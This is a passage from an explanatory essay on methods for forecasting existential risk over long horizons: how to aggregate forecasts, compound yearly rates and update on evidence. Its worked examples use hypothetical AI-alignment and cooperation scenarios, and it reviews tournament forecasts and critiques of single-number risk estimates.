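One objection is that people who are optimistic about one stage tend to be optimistic about the others. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of things going wrong at each of six stages, and another gives 99%. Multiplying across the stages gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the simulation instead picks one of their two answers at random for each stage, the average is 2.6%, because most of the forecasts it builds contain several of the optimist's low numbers.

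The essay's author replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the alignment stage. The author also thought that a change of about half mattered little when the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude. That may be fair for a rough picture of the uncertainty, but an error of that size is large in a headline estimate.

A second objection concerns the average itself. The essay treats the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might live in. Suppose there are a million such worlds, half with a 1% risk of catastrophe and half with a 49% risk. About 5,000 of the first group and 245,000 of the second would be lost, so the overall risk is 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which doesn't match the number of worlds lost. The geometric mean would also give zero if even one world had no risk and none was certain to be lost.

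Someone who used the 9% would turn down good bets. For example, a bet might pay $80 if the event happens and lose $20 if it doesn't. At a probability of 25%, this bet gains $5 on average, but at 9% it appears to lose about $11.

The geometric mean has performed well in tests that combined different people's forecasts of the same event, where each forecast was an imperfect reading of the same evidence. But once a forecaster has settled on a set of possible worlds and their probabilities, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the risks in those worlds, weighted by probability.

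The essay's main point was that an average risk can combine very different possibilities. About half of its synthetic forecasts gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. Drawing each stage's estimate separately probably exaggerates the share of low-risk worlds. The spread is still a good reason to investigate which kind of world we live in, but it doesn't make the average risk 1.6%.

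### Several kinds of catastrophe

The risks of different kinds of existential catastrophe combine in the same way as yearly risks, because humanity has to avoid all of them. Shared causes, such as a war that makes several dangers worse, therefore tend to lower the total risk if each individual risk stays the same.

Ord's estimates for the separate dangers, such as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, add up to about 19%, and combining them as independent risks gives about 18%. His stated total is one in six, or about 17%. Some positive correlation between the dangers would explain the lower total, but the estimates are too rough for a one-point difference to mean much.

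The order in which the dangers come changes each one's share of the total risk but not the total itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 10 percentage points of Ord's total to AI, which is right if AI comes first. The other dangers, whose combined risk is 7.4% if they are independent of AI, then threaten only the remaining 90% of worlds and add 6.7 points. If the others come first, they account for 7.4 points and AI for 9.3.

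The order matters more when the risks are large. If AI carried a 75% risk, a later danger with a 20% risk would add only five percentage points to the total, because just a quarter of possible worlds would reach it. Removing the AI risk would make work on the later danger four times as valuable, since every world would then reach that danger.

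## How to build a long-run estimate

A long-run estimate can allow for shared causes if the forecaster works in this order:

1. Define the outcome and choose the dates.
2. Separate the dangers that last from those that come with a single transition.
3. Name a few facts that affect many years or several dangers at once, and give a probability to each combination of them.
4. For each combination, estimate the yearly rates, given survival to the start of each year.
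5. Compound the rates within each combination, then average the results.
6. Revise the probabilities of the combinations as evidence arrives.
7. Report the risk at several dates, and how far it moves when the model has a different shape.

### The outcome and the dates

Suppose a forecaster in January 2027 wants to know the risk of existential catastrophe from any cause by the end of 2036, 2046, 2126 and 3026. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.)

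Even published questions sometimes leave out the date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave a range of language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI experts. The question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but sets no deadline. An answer of 10% could therefore mean a yearly rate of about 1% if the deadline is ten years away, or about 0.01% if it is a thousand years away. The models' answers are also weak as independent evidence, because language models learn from text that includes people's own estimates.

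A long-run estimate also needs to distinguish collapse from permanent collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilisation could recover even from a long collapse, and that the chance of recovery after a collapse is a different quantity from the chance of collapse. If there is a 10% chance of collapse by 2126 and a 20% chance that humanity never recovers from one, the existential risk from collapse is 2%. Quoting the 20% without saying that it assumes a collapse would overstate the risk tenfold.

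Changing the question can shrink a disagreement between forecasters. Lohn cites a study in which AI "skeptics" put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction, the two groups gave medians of 30% and 40%.

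### Four possible worlds for the next century

The forecaster treats the AI transition as a step risk that runs from 2032 to 2041, and groups nuclear war, pandemics and everything else into a single state risk that continues throughout.

The two shared drivers that matter most in this example are whether alignment is easy or hard and whether the great powers cooperate. Cooperation affects the risk of war and pandemics as well as how carefully companies build AI. The forecaster gives hard alignment a 30% chance. Strong cooperation gets a 50% chance if alignment is hard and 40% if it is easy, because visible failures might frighten governments into working together. Multiplying these probabilities gives the four joint probabilities in the table.

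| World | Probability | Other dangers, per year | AI transition, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment, strong cooperation | 28% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Easy alignment, weak cooperation | 42% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Hard alignment, strong cooperation | 15% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Hard alignment, weak cooperation | 15% | 0.1% | 50% |

Within each world, the forecaster knows the rates and can compound them. In the last world, for example, humanity has a 50% chance of getting through the transition and a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of escaping the other dangers for a century. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance of survival, so the risk by 2126 is 55%. To estimate the risk by 2036, halfway through the transition, the forecaster assumes a constant yearly rate within those ten years.

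| World | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2126 | By 3026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment, strong cooperation | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3% | 19% |
| Easy alignment, weak cooperation | 3% | 6% | 13% | 65% |
| Hard alignment, strong cooperation | 11% | 20% | 22% | 35% |
| Hard alignment, weak cooperation | 30% | 51% | 55% | 82% |
| Weighted average | 7.6% | 14% | 18% | 50% |

The averages imply a yearly rate of 0.07% until the end of 2031, 1.5% for the next five years, 1.3% for the five after that and 0.06% from then on. The rate drops from 1.5% to 1.3% only because the worst worlds become less likely the longer humanity survives.

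No single yearly rate could represent this sequence. Compounding the 2027 rate over the century gives a risk of 6%, while compounding the rate from the early 2030s gives 78%.

### New evidence

Suppose that in 2028 researchers run a good test of whether they can detect hidden goals in the newest AI systems. The forecaster thinks the test has a 60% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. A failure is then three times as likely in the hard worlds, so it triples the odds that alignment is hard, from 3:7 to 9:7. The probability rises from 30% to 56%, and the risk by 2126 rises from 18% to 25%. If the test succeeds, the probability falls to 18% and the risk to 14%. (These figures ignore the short time that has passed.)

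The forecaster can check the original estimate of 18% by averaging the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. The test has a 32% chance of failing overall, which would raise the estimate to 25%, and a 68% chance of passing, which would lower it to 14%. The weighted average is about 18%, which matches the original estimate. If it were 22%, the forecaster should have said 22% already.

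Quiet years before 2032 are much weaker evidence. They slightly raise the probability of strong cooperation, under which other dangers are smaller. But the yearly risk in that period doesn't depend on alignment, so only survival through the transition is evidence about alignment. If humanity reaches 2042, the probability that alignment is hard will have fallen from 30% to 22%, even without any safety tests.

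The most useful thing to find out depends on the horizon:

| If the forecaster learned that | Risk by 2126 | Risk by 3026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 9% | 46% |
| Alignment is hard | 38% | 58% |
| Cooperation is strong | 9% | 24% |
| Cooperation is weak | 24% | 69% |

Over a century, alignment changes the estimate by 29 percentage points and cooperation changes it by 15. Over a thousand years, alignment changes it by 12 points and cooperation by 45, because humanity goes through the AI transition only once, while the risk from other dangers keeps accumulating.

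### How much the shape of the model matters

The example assumes that cooperation stays strong or weak for a thousand years and that AI stops being dangerous in 2042. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the forecaster should try others.

| Version of the model | Risk by 2126 | Risk by 3026 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18% | 50% |
| Cooperation changes at random every 20 years, with a 43% chance of being strong | 18% | 54% |
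| If alignment is hard, AI goes on adding 0.5% a year after 2041 | 24% | 62% |
| All risks nearly vanish after 2126 | 18% | 18% |

The century figure changes fairly little, but the thousand-year figure ranges from 18% to 62% even when the four worlds and the transition risks stay the same. Publishing only the 50% figure would hide that range.

Sepulveda-Jimenez reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 paper on the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question the paper calls "deliberately ill-posed". The paper compares three kinds of model. In the first, the risk is high for a while and then falls, as in the time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves between stages, and any of several dangers can end it. In the third, the risk depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. In all three, the unknown rates can be high together or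 low together, and the natural rate comes from the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from past survival.

The median risk ranges from about 1% to about 49%, equivalent to constant yearly rates of 0.001% and 0.067%. According to the abstract, the choice of structure accounts for almost all of this spread, which is wider than the uncertainty within any single model.

Sepulveda-Jimenez also tried to narrow the range with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The forecasters had estimated extinction by 2100, while the model concerns unrecoverable collapse, and the forecasts barely changed the results once the model allowed for this difference. If nobody knows what share of such collapses end in extinction, a 1% forecast of extinction is consistent with a 1% risk of collapse or a much higher one.

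It isn't clear whether the paper has been peer reviewed. The two ends of its range may also not be estimates of the same risk. The abstract labels the lowest figure "post-alignment", which suggests that this figure assumes the AI problem has already been solved. Some of the spread would then come from that assumption rather than from how the rate changes over time. The hypothetical example still gives more than a threefold range without a change in assumptions like this, so the main conclusion seems right.

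### Forecasts for several dates

One source for the rates is a set of forecasts of how likely the same event is to happen by different dates, which the tournament provides.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, then in mixed groups, and finally read what other groups had argued. They could revise their answers after each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and, on some questions, for predicting other participants' answers.

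If the probability of an event is P₁ by year t₁ and P₂ by year t₂, the implied yearly rate in between is

1 − ((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))^(1/(t₂ − t₁))

Clancy used this formula to get the specialists' rates for engineered pandemics given earlier. The table adds the superforecasters' rates and the rates for natural pandemics. It includes only pandemics in which the pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, and treats the first period as seven years.

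| Pathogen and forecasters | Median by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25%, 1.5%, 4% | 0.036% | 0.063% | 0.051% |
| Engineered, specialists | 1.22%, 8%, 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5%, 1.69%, 3.62% | 0.072% | 0.060% | 0.040% |
| Natural, specialists | 1%, 5%, 8.14% | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.067% |

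The rate changes over time in all four rows. It peaks between 2030 and 2050 in three of them, and the superforecasters' rate for natural pandemics falls throughout.

Clancy wanted to know whether the forecasters expected a "time of perils" for biology, in which engineered pandemics become a growing danger compared with natural ones. The superforecasters did, estimating that engineered pandemics were half as likely as natural ones before 2030, about equally likely between 2030 and 2050, and 1.3 times as likely afterwards. For the specialists, the ratio of engineered to natural risk rises from 1.2 to 1.7 and then drops to 0.7, so the peril looks temporary based on their medians.

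The fall needn't mean that the forecasters expected a safer world, since uncertainty about a fixed rate also makes the implied rate fall.

Medians can also imply a rate that nobody believes. Suppose three forecasters give risks of 1%, 5% and 8% by 2050 and, in the same order, 12%, 6% and 9% by 2100. The medians are 5% and 9%, which imply a 4.2% risk between 2050 and 2100 for a world that reaches 2050 safely. But the first forecaster's figures imply 11% for that period, and the other two's imply about 1% each. It is safer to convert each forecaster's answers into a survival curve and then average the curves.

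Clancy's conversion for extinction from engineered pathogens assumes no risk until the technology exists, so the yearly risk depends on the start date. A 1% risk by 2100 is 0.014% a year if the danger begins in 2030 and 0.025% if it begins in 2060.

The converted rates can help a reader judge whether to speed up science. In Clancy's model, faster science is worthwhile if the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to mortality and can't end civilisation. The tournament forecasts are well below that limit. If the dangers could cause extinction, the answer depends on whose forecasts the reader trusts. In one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good at the specialists' rate if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' rate is 140 times lower, so the future would have to be worth far more for the harm to outweigh the good.

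The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also published forecasts of the overall risk by 2100. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. Spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the extinction figures come to 0.08% and 0.013% a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that months of argument did little to bring the groups together, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. It also reports that the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. Those estimates may reflect good judgment, but skill at predicting opinions doesn't necessarily extend to predicting pandemics.

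The results so far don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute expects the 2030 questions to show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. Those questions still won't test any forecast for 2100.

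Past events can also supply some rates, if the forecaster counts how often events begin rather than how many years they affect. In forecasts of possible precursors of existential risk, Samotsvety (2024) found 12 years that met its pandemic threshold but only four pandemic beginnings. In a 100-year record, 12 pandemic years would suggest a rate of 12% a year and a 72% chance over the next decade. Four beginnings in the other 88 years would suggest 4.5% a year and 37% over the decade. The second method is right for estimating the chance of a new pandemic, because the same disease often causes consecutive pandemic years.

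### Conditional forecasts

To fill in a table of possible worlds, a forecaster needs to estimate the risk if alignment is hard, the risk if it is easy, and the probability that it is hard. Together, these estimates should give the overall forecast. If someone answers 40%, 4% and 30% but puts the overall risk at 25%, at least one of the four numbers needs to change, because the first three imply an overall risk of about 15%.

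The number of questions grows quickly with the number of drivers. Two drivers with two settings each give four worlds, and five drivers give 32. Few people can hold 32 distinct views about the future, so it makes sense to choose only the drivers that affect the answer most.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as estimates of a policy's effect. Suppose an international treaty on AI would cut the risk from 40% to 30% if alignment is hard and from 4% to 3% if it is easy. Governments sign the treaty 60% of the time when alignment is hard, because accidents frighten them, and 10% of the time when it is easy. If alignment has a 30% chance of being hard, the risk is 22% in futures with a treaty and 10% in futures without one. The treaty lowers the risk in both cases, but a forecaster who compared only the 22% and the 10% would advise against signing it.

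### Causal networks

A causal network avoids this mistake by recording what affects what. In the treaty example, arrows run from alignment difficulty to both the treaty and catastrophe, and from the treaty to catastrophe. To estimate what signing would do, the forecaster sets the treaty to "signed" and leaves the probability that alignment is hard unchanged.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on estimating the risk from AI, builds a Bayesian network, in which each item has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. In its introductory example, there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is feasible and, if it is, an 80% chance that somebody builds it, so the overall chance is 24%. The essay then adds a 60% chance of a strong incentive to build it. If AI is feasible, the chance that somebody builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without, which lowers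 the overall chance to 17%.

The essay treats the difference as an error from leaving out a cause. But the new figures imply a 56% chance that somebody builds feasible AI, not 80%, and a person who had already allowed for weak incentives when giving the 80% would have no reason to lower it. The network shows that the two guesses disagree, but the forecaster still has to decide which was wrong.

Leaving out a cause leads to a larger error when that cause affects several steps. Suppose companies also deploy the AI they have built 90% of the time with the incentive and 20% without it. Accounting for the incentive in both steps gives a 15% chance of deployment. Multiplying the 17% by the average chance of deployment, 62%, gives only 10%.

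The essay's full model puts the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.7% (±1.3 percentage points) by 2070 and 6.5% (±4.3 percentage points) by 2100. Those figures imply a yearly rate of 0.17% between 2070 and 2100, several times the average rate before 2070. If people have built human-level AI by 2070, the risk by that year is 5.3%. The two figures for 2070 are consistent with about a 32% chance of human-level AI by then. The margins reflect uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that an arrow in the model is missing or points the wrong way.

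The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project used the same approach to map how disagreements about AI progress, takeoff and alignment depend on one another. Even without numbers, such a map can help two people who disagree about the total find where their views diverge. Adding numbers gets harder as the map grows, because each added cause with two settings doubles the number of probabilities needed for everything it directly affects, and most of those probabilities will be guesses.

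Networks of this kind often describe a single stretch of time. A Markov chain suits conditions that come and go, such as a great-power war, because it includes the chance of moving between conditions as well as the risk within each. Suppose wars begin at a rate of 1% a year and last five years on average, and the yearly existential risk is 0.05% in peace and 1% in war. Starting from peace, the risk over a century is 8.7%. Compounding the long-run average yearly risk gives 9.1%, which is close because the wars are short compared with a century.

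A commenter on Ismam's *Existential risk modelling*, a post about these chains, noted that one fixed set of rates would make Ord's risks compound too fast. The forecaster should therefore run the chain for each plausible set of rates and average the results.

### A review of 67 estimates

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) examined 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method on how rigorous it is, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are for policy, and they found no single best method.

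The easiest methods to use need almost no evidence about particular dangers. One is the doomsday argument, which is based on the idea that we probably don't live in the first few percent of human history, or among the first few percent of all humans. Beard and colleagues cite one version that gives humanity less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, and another that gives a 20% chance of dying out in the next century. At a constant yearly rate, the first comes to at most 0.05% a century, so the second estimate is at least 400 times higher. Beard and colleagues rate the argument very low on everything except ease of use, though they think it might help someone choose a prior.

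Simple models based on data do better, but their results can still differ wildly. Two groups estimated the risk that research on making influenza more dangerous would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated nuclear risk using a chain of four events, and he openly chose evidence that would keep him from seeming alarmist. In both cases, the choice of inputs was a bigger problem than the formula used to combine them.

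Beard and colleagues think researchers should use structured expert elicitation more, especially the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. This process makes experts give reasons that others can check, but it can't supply missing evidence, and experts may still disagree at the end, as they did in the tournament.

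They also complain that researchers keep quoting poorly made estimates when better ones exist. They add that no method removes the problem that an estimate can change the risk by prompting people to act. The reviewers therefore assume that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now, and suspect that this assumption usually makes future risk look too high.

### Whether to give one number at all

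Some critics think the probability of AI catastrophe shouldn't be given as a single number. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, could estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The upper figure is Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

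A probability alone doesn't show the size of that gap. Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's 25% could therefore mean 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of safety, or 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance. Plausibility, which is certainty of catastrophe plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

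Combining experts is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe.

| What the rest of each expert's view means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of safety | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule throws out the cases where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts those cases as ignorance. Neither rule suits experts who have read the same articles. For them, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling. Lohn admits that the rules give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that experts have had more practice at giving probabilities.

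Another critic calls probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes "non-canonical", meaning that reasonable people who start from different theories won't converge on one figure. An asteroid heading for Earth would be unprecedented for anyone alive, but astronomers agree on how asteroids move, so new observations would bring their estimates together. People who disagree about the risk from AI don't agree on how it would cause a catastrophe.

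Suppose one theory gives a 50% risk and another gives 1%, and both predict everything that has happened so far equally well. Someone who gives the first theory 90% of the weight estimates the risk at 45%, while someone who gives it 10% estimates 6%. Further evidence that both theories predict equally well will not change either estimate. Supporters of the two theories may even interpret the same event in opposite ways, with one side seeing an AI that finds many security flaws as a weapon and the other seeing it as a defence. The critic adds that no test applied after a finite time can show that a loss is "permanent", so any workable definition will misclassify some futures.

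One reader replied that there is already plenty of evidence, since arguments about AI rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can check. The critic answered that evidence only helps if the rival theories predict different things. The critic is right, and the example's quiet years before 2032 helped little because both theories predicted them. But the safety test did help, because it was three times as likely to fail if alignment was hard.

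The critic proposes a similar remedy, in which the two sides agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe and on which way it would move their estimates. Any list of such events will have gaps. Samotsvety included a category for unlisted precursors, and its four forecasters gave it between 15% and 30%, with an aggregate of 21%.

Anyone using these tools still has to weigh the possibilities before acting. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 20, so it is worth funding if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. An expert who gives the catastrophe 0.1% Belief and 99.7% Plausibility hasn't said whether to fund the programme. By funding it or refusing to, a government implicitly judges whether at least 4.9% of the expert's ignorance should count towards catastrophe. A government that plans for the worst plausible case counts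 all of it.

Lohn would still ask for the probability and for the strength of the evidence on each side, which seems the better policy. A decision-maker can then see how much of the weight comes from evidence and how much somebody had to choose. In the worked example, a reader who rejects the 30% chance that alignment is hard can substitute another figure and quickly recalculate the total.

### When the simple model is enough

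Forecasters often don't need to model four worlds. If the summed yearly risk stays below 10% under every rate the forecaster considers plausible, compounding the average rate gives an answer within about 5% of the correct one. For example, a finance ministry that values projects over 30 years and thinks the yearly rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% should put the total risk at 2.91%. Compounding the average rate of 0.1% gives 2.96%.

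Suppose an average yearly risk of 0.1% reflects a 1% chance that the yearly rate is 10% and a 99% chance that it is zero. The risk over 30 years is then just under 1%, whereas the simple model, which treats each year as independent, gives about 3%.

Compounding also works over long periods if there are enough past events to estimate a stable average rate well, even if the risk varies between quiet years and random crises. Suppose the record suggests an average of one event a century, and the forecaster relies almost entirely on that record. With only one event in 100 years, the chance of another in the next century is about 50%, because the true rate could easily be much lower. With ten events in 1,000 years it is 61%, and with 100 events in 10,000 years it is 63%, the same as for a known rate. Large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts come closest to having a long enough record. Existential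 catastrophes will never have one, so the forecaster needs a rate for smaller events and a separate estimate of how often one becomes an existential catastrophe.

AI risk passes the first test only over short periods, and only for people who are confident that even the highest plausible yearly rate is low. For someone who thinks a rate of 5% a year is possible, it fails after two years.
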